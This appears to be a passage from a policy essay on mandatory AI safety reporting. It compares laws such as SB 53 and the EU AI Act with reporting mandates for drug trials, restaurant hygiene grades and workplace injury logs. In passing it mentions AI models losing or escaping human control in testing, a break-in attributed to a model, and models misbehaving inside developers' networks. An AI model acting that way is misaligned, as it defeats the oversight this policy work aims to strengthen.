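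It is less certain whether the AI Office can check the answers. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. That is about one person for each company that received the copyright questions, and those questions need no model testing.

The public doesn't know how many incident reports companies filed in California in 2026, because the reports are confidential and the first yearly summary isn't due until 2027.

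### Evaluators inside companies and the objections to mandates

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to put SB 53 into practice, say that governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early, but that serious harm may come first if they wait for proof. Like Casper and colleagues, they propose a law that produces evidence. Singer and colleagues think California still has to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and build up the capacity to check companies' claims.

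Mandates can also reduce the disadvantages of being open. In Verrecchia's model, a company stays silent partly because publishing helps its rivals. If every company has to publish the same kinds of facts, each still reveals information to its rivals but also learns about them. A careful developer also no longer looks worse than a secretive one just because it alone reported its accidents.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed much stricter rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and give the government power to block risky training. Under his proposal, a developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

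Evaluators inside a company could reduce losses at all three stages. The company couldn't refuse them, and they could look at internal records instead of a selection prepared for visitors. They could also count every test, including those whose results the company never published, and so supply the total that outsiders almost always lack. The law would still have to let them publish what they found. Otherwise the public would be asked to trust a verdict, which is the situation Cotra criticises.

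People who work alongside a company's staff every day may come to share the company's views. METR has acknowledged that its need for good relationships influenced what it published, even though its evaluators weren't based at the companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission directly employs the inspectors it stations at nuclear power plants and rotates them to limit this problem. A government could do the same for AI, though it would have to compete with the developers for the few qualified people.

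David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," Axios reported in December. The worry is that large companies will shape the rules to suit themselves and impose costs that smaller competitors can't afford. An approval process for training runs could well have that effect. The charge fits laws that only require reporting less well, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act put their heaviest duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue. So far, industry's better-documented influence has been to weaken SB 53.

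A less visible form of capture occurs when the same small group of experts advises on the rules, enforces them and works for the companies. Three contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services. These moves are not evidence of bad faith, and a regulator needs people who understand the technology. Disclosing such moves, as the Carnegie report does, at least lets readers take them into account.

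Critics also expect companies to meet the letter of the law with long documents that reveal little, and the thin training data summaries in Europe support this prediction. Regulators can make this harder by asking every company the same specific questions, such as how many times it lost control of a model in testing, and by auditing a random sample of the answers. The penalty also has to be large enough to deter dishonest reports. A developer with $50 billion in revenue risks a fine of up to $1.5 billion under the AI Act but only $1 million per violation in California. If an honest report would cost it $100 million in lost sales, California's fine alone wouldn't deter a dishonest one, though the embarrassment of being caught might.

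The Commission has asked leading developers how they protect their models from theft, and a file with all the answers would be extremely useful to a thief. Regulators can reduce this risk by asking for less detail, inspecting some documents at the company's offices and storing the rest offline. They can't remove it completely, so they have good reason to collect security plans sparingly. The risk doesn't justify withholding incident counts, though, because those would be of little use to a thief.

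Finally, reports may become less candid once they can hurt the company that writes them. Liability already discourages companies from publishing bad news, and it gives their lawyers a reason to tone down compulsory reports too. SB 53 reduces this pressure by keeping incident reports out of public records and by punishing a failure to report rather than the incident itself. Legislators could also bar the use of prompt, honest reports as evidence against the company, while letting injured people prove their case from other documents. But the state could still pass a report to another agency, which might then investigate, so companies would still have some reason to describe accidents as narrowly as the law allows.

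## What mandatory reporting did in medicine, restaurants and workplaces

AI reporting laws are too new to measure how much they improve the evidence about developers. Older reporting rules for drug trials, restaurant kitchens and workplace injuries provide a better test, because researchers have checked the reports against other records.

### Two sets of records on antidepressants

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it plans to use in its application. It commits to its methods before the trial and sends in the raw data afterwards, and FDA statisticians check the analysis. Medical journals, by contrast, receive only the results that someone chooses to submit.

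Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared FDA files with journal articles for 74 trials of 12 approved antidepressants. They noted the FDA's verdict on each trial and looked for a matching article. If they couldn't find one, they asked the manufacturer.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive anyway | No article |
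|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read all 51 articles would have found 48 positive trials, or 94 percent. In the FDA's files, 51 percent were positive.

Missing trials explain only half of that gap. If every article had matched the FDA's judgement of its trial, 37 of the 51 would have been positive, or 73 percent. The other 21 points come from the 11 articles that presented a disappointing trial as a success. These articles emphasised a different, favourable result, and nine of them omitted the main result.

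The journals also exaggerated the size of the drugs' benefit. By the FDA's figures, patients on the drug did better than those on a placebo by an average of 0.31 standard deviations across all 74 trials, with 0.37 for the published trials and 0.15 for the unpublished ones. The journal articles gave 0.41, about a third more than the full record. The absence of the unpublished trials therefore accounts for about 0.06 of the exaggeration, and articles that reported a larger benefit than the FDA found in the same trials account for about 0.04.

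A reader who knew about all 74 trials and trusted the 51 articles would have calculated that between 65 and 96 percent of the trials were positive. The true figure, 51 percent, is outside that range because bounds allow for missing results but not for false ones. A scorecard that counts the companies that refused to answer can be wrong for the same reason if nobody audits the answers from the others.

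Even the FDA's record has gaps. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, a separate analysis of FDA files, found that the agency's released material lacked average results for nine trials in which the drug failed to beat the placebo. The files also omit trials run after approval. Turner and colleagues studied only drugs that won approval, so their figures leave out drugs that companies abandoned.

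### The duty to post trial results

In 2007, Congress required the sponsors of many trials to post their results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. Detailed rules did not take effect until 2017. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found 4,209 trials whose results were due under those rules by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41 percent of these trials, late for 23 percent, and not at all for 36 percent.

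Companies complied more often than universities and hospitals, even though they have the strongest commercial reason to hide a bad result. The US government's own trials had the worst record, with 31 percent reported on time. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports the same pattern in France, where private sponsors made results available within three years for 69 percent of trials completed in 2021, and public sponsors for 21 percent. Sponsors with many registered trials also did much better than those with few, probably because they have staff for the paperwork.

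Much of the failure to report trial results therefore seems to come from disorganisation. But once results were overdue, companies were less likely than other sponsors to post them at all, which looks more like a decision to withhold them.

Compliance has improved only modestly since then. According to FDA (2026), 29.6 percent of the studies that the rules very probably cover have no reported results, though the agency may not have counted studies the way DeVito and colleagues did. On March 30, the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that the average time to post results also exceeded the one-year limit.

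The law allows fines of up to $15,107 a day, or about $5.5 million for a year's delay, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But as of this summer, FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight formal notices since 2021 and no fines. The agency had also sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. Perhaps most recipients posted their results after the warning, or the FDA rarely followed up. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reported two more letters in October.

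Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group, petitioned the FDA to impose fines. The agency refused but agreed to publish its preliminary notices, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. UAEM then pressured sponsors itself. Its *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) reports that compliance among 39 sponsors rose by an average of 2.17 percent in about three months. The analysis gives no figure for sponsors UAEM did not pressure, so some of the rise might have happened anyway.

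Many trials also fall outside the law. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* counted 1,468 overdue trials without results on the site, and the American law seemed to cover only four of them. The researchers thought four was a large undercount, since an American court had just extended the law to older trials. The registry is also incomplete. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, researchers had registered only 64 percent of 1,091 trials before starting them.

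### Whether the published record became more honest

The published record on antidepressants improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer drugs. Half the trials were positive, as before. The share of negative trials that journals reported accurately rose from 11 to 47 percent, and the exaggeration of the drugs' benefit fell from 0.10 to 0.05.

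The drugs varied widely around this average. All five negative trials of levomilnacipran and vortioxetine were published accurately, compared with two of five for desvenlafaxine and none of five for vilazodone.

Registration seems to have made publication more likely. All 22 trials for which Turner and colleagues list a public registry number reached a journal in some form, while six of the eight without a number never did. The unregistered trials were probably older, so general changes in attitude may explain part of the difference. Registration didn't guarantee an accurate article. Two registered desvenlafaxine trials that had failed appeared only in a combined paper with a positive result.

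Turner and colleagues credit policy changes with a major role in the improvement, but they think lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought much of it anyway. One of the policy changes came from leading medical journals, which announced in 2004 that they would publish only trials that researchers had registered in advance. The registration rate rose by 73 percent over five months the following year. Researchers who ignored the rule risked losing the publication they wanted, and no official had to decide to fine them.

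### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years before diners could easily see the results. In late 1997, a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. From January 1998, inspectors gave each restaurant a grade card, with an A for a score of 90 or more out of 100. Some cities in the county made restaurants put the card in the window, while others for a time let owners choose.

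This let Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compare compulsory with voluntary disclosure of the same measurement:

| Estimated effect of the cards | Display compulsory | Display voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Hygiene scores | up 5.3% | up 3.9% |
| Revenue of a restaurant with an A | up 5.7% | up 3.3% |
| Hospital admissions for food-borne illness | down 20% | down 13% |

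Voluntary display raised hygiene scores nearly as much as compulsory display, as the theory of unravelling would predict. Jin and Leslie caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because owners in the voluntary cities could expect display to become compulsory soon.

The revenue figures fit the theory less well. Where display was voluntary, restaurants with a B or C did not earn significantly less than those with an A. Jin and Leslie suggest that diners who saw no card assumed the inspector hadn't come yet. A restaurant with a bad grade could therefore pass for one that hadn't been graded yet, as companies do in Dye's model. Compulsory display mostly prevented this.

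Whether kitchens became cleaner is much less certain. After the cards arrived, unusually many restaurants scored exactly 90, and Jin and Leslie think inspectors overlooked a violation to help restaurants that would otherwise have just missed an A. The share with an A grew from 58 percent at the start to 83 percent by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project. The law professor Daniel Ho later found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A, which made the grade almost useless for choosing between them.

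Hospital admissions were supposed to be the decisive evidence because restaurant inspectors have no influence over them. But the county had only 309 to 431 admissions a year for food-borne illness, so the 13.3 percent drop in 1998 was roughly 50 people. In 2019, Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the result with more data and found that California's largest salmonella outbreak had hit the south of the state before grading began, which made the following period look healthier. Other southern counties that hadn't changed their grading showed the same apparent benefit. This leaves little reason to rely on the 20 percent figure.

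The cards still gave diners a grade for nearly every restaurant, including those that would rather have hidden it. Lenient inspectors make all the grades less informative, but that is a different problem from seeing only the grades that owners choose to show. Jin and Leslie (2009) later found in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene* that chains have a reputation to protect, but that posted grades improved hygiene anyway. They concluded that reputation "may be a poor substitute for full information."

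### Injuries missing from employers' logs

Most American employers with more than ten workers must keep a log of work-related injuries that need more than first aid. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses these logs for a yearly survey. Employers therefore decide what enters the official figures, but injured workers also appear in hospital records and insurance claims.

In 2006, Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues matched such records in Michigan and estimated that the survey missed up to 68 percent of work-related injuries and illnesses. In 2004, J. Paul Leigh and colleagues had estimated the national figure at 33 to 69 percent. Some of these omissions broke no rule, because the survey did not cover the self-employed or the smallest farms. The estimates also depend on how many injuries researchers think went entirely unrecorded.

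Employers may leave injuries out of their logs because a long log can attract inspectors, cost a manager a bonus or lose the company a contract. Workers may also keep quiet. When the Government Accountability Office surveyed occupational health practitioners in 2009, about two thirds said they had seen workers who feared punishment for reporting an injury, and more than half said they had felt pressure from companies to play injuries down. Cases can also go unrecorded because a clerk misunderstands the rules or a disease appears years after the worker has left.

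The logs are especially misleading for comparing companies. Tahira Probst and colleagues (2008) checked the logs of 38 construction companies against medical records. Companies whose workers described a poor attitude to safety had logged 19 percent of the injuries they should have, compared with 53 percent at companies whose workers described a good attitude. At those rates, a company in the first group could have almost three times as many injuries as one in the second and report the same number.

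Employers underreported severe injuries even under simpler rules. Since 2015, they have had to report every amputation and hospital admission to the regulator, usually within 24 hours. They sent about 10,400 reports in the first year, but officials estimated that employers had failed to report perhaps half of the cases or more. Employers can also easily escape penalties for gaps in their ordinary logs, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2012 that the regulator can't punish a missing entry after six months.

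### Which mandates reduced selection

These cases suggest that a reporting mandate needs four conditions to work. The regulator needs a complete list of what companies should report and a measurement that the companies don't control. Companies need to lose something if they fail to report, and the public has to see the results.

| Record | Complete list | Who measures | Cost of not reporting | Public |
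|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA approval files | yes, for trials in the application | company, with an FDA check | no approval | mostly, some only on request |
| ClinicalTrials.gov results | partly | sponsor | fines that the FDA does not seem to use | yes |
| Los Angeles grade cards | yes | county inspectors | possible penalties and suspicious diners | yes |
| Injury logs | no | employer | small fines, seldom | partly |

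These four cases can't show how much each condition contributes, because the weaker mandates are missing more than one. The FDA and ClinicalTrials.gov records come closest to a fair comparison, since companies run many of the trials in both. The FDA gets the results it needs because a company can't sell the drug without them. Companies lose little by reporting late to ClinicalTrials.gov, and most results there missed the deadline. The comparison is imperfect because many of the trials on ClinicalTrials.gov are run by universities that never apply to sell a drug.

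Publicity can strengthen a penalty if someone outside the company has established the facts. The economist Matthew Johnson found in 2020 that a press release about one workplace's safety violations reduced violations at similar workplaces nearby about as much as 210 extra inspections would. Publishing employers' own injury logs would be riskier, because it would give employers another reason to leave injuries out.

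In *How to Get All Trials Reported*, Goldacre (2015) called for audits, better data and individual accountability. Audits are the easiest of these to copy. DeVito and colleagues used software and public data to find the overdue trials, and they publish an updated list naming the sponsors. They could do this only because sponsors had to register their trials, which made it possible to see which results were missing.

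### How far the comparison holds for AI

AI has no registry like the one for drug trials. A drug trial has patients, a starting date and usually an ethics committee, so it is fairly clear what counts as one. But an engineer can run a safety test on a model in a morning, change one instruction and run it again. Requiring developers to register every run would produce millions of entries, far too many for anyone to read. If the rule covered only important tests, the company would get to decide which ones were important.

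Large training runs are easier to count. A run that reaches California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would keep 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips busy for more than nine months, at a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, so the chips' owner and the power company would both notice it. A regulator could therefore keep a nearly complete list of such runs and ask about each one, including those for models that the developer never released. The list would omit capable models that need less computing, and companies might dispute whether several stages of training count as one run.

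Regulators could apply the FDA's protocol to AI developers' tests. Before a developer finished training a model, it would file the tests it planned to use for its release decision, the number of runs and the result that would count as a failure. It could still run any number of informal tests, but it would have to publish the result of every test it had filed. It therefore couldn't quietly replace a failed test with one the model passed, the way the 11 antidepressant articles switched outcomes.

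Measurement is a harder problem. Los Angeles inspectors deducted three points for evidence of cockroaches and five for food at the wrong temperature. People can dispute those weights, but they broadly agree that cockroaches in a kitchen are bad and know how to look for them. AI researchers have no comparable agreement on how to measure whether a model would escape human control. Leslie has warned that a grade based on poor criteria can make things worse. In an article by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), he said that health insurers might change their behaviour to get a good grade even if the criteria were wrong for them. AI developers might respond to an official safety grade in the same way.

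Regulators can count incidents without settling how to measure risk, but current AI laws require developers to notice, classify and report their own incidents. This looks more like the injury logs than the restaurant grades, so many omissions are likely, perhaps most from the least careful companies. Regulators would need a second source, like the hospitals and insurers that Rosenman and colleagues used. For AI, companies that rent out computing power or owners of systems that a model attacks could be that source. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the July break-in before OpenAI did. But no one outside the developer would have a record of a model misbehaving entirely inside the developer's own network.

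Frontier developers would be easier to inspect than restaurants because there are so few of them. Los Angeles needed about 75,000 inspections in 2003 to keep its restaurant grades current, while a regulator with a few dozen staff could station inspectors at every frontier developer in the country. Resident inspectors might be too lenient, though, since the scores of exactly 90 suggest that even inspectors who visit thousands of restaurants are reluctant to give low grades.

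AI reports would also need much shorter deadlines than drug trial reports. Sponsors in DeVito and colleagues' study took a median of 424 days to post results. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and its successor in November. With a delay that long, the public would learn the first model's test results about a year after Anthropic replaced it.
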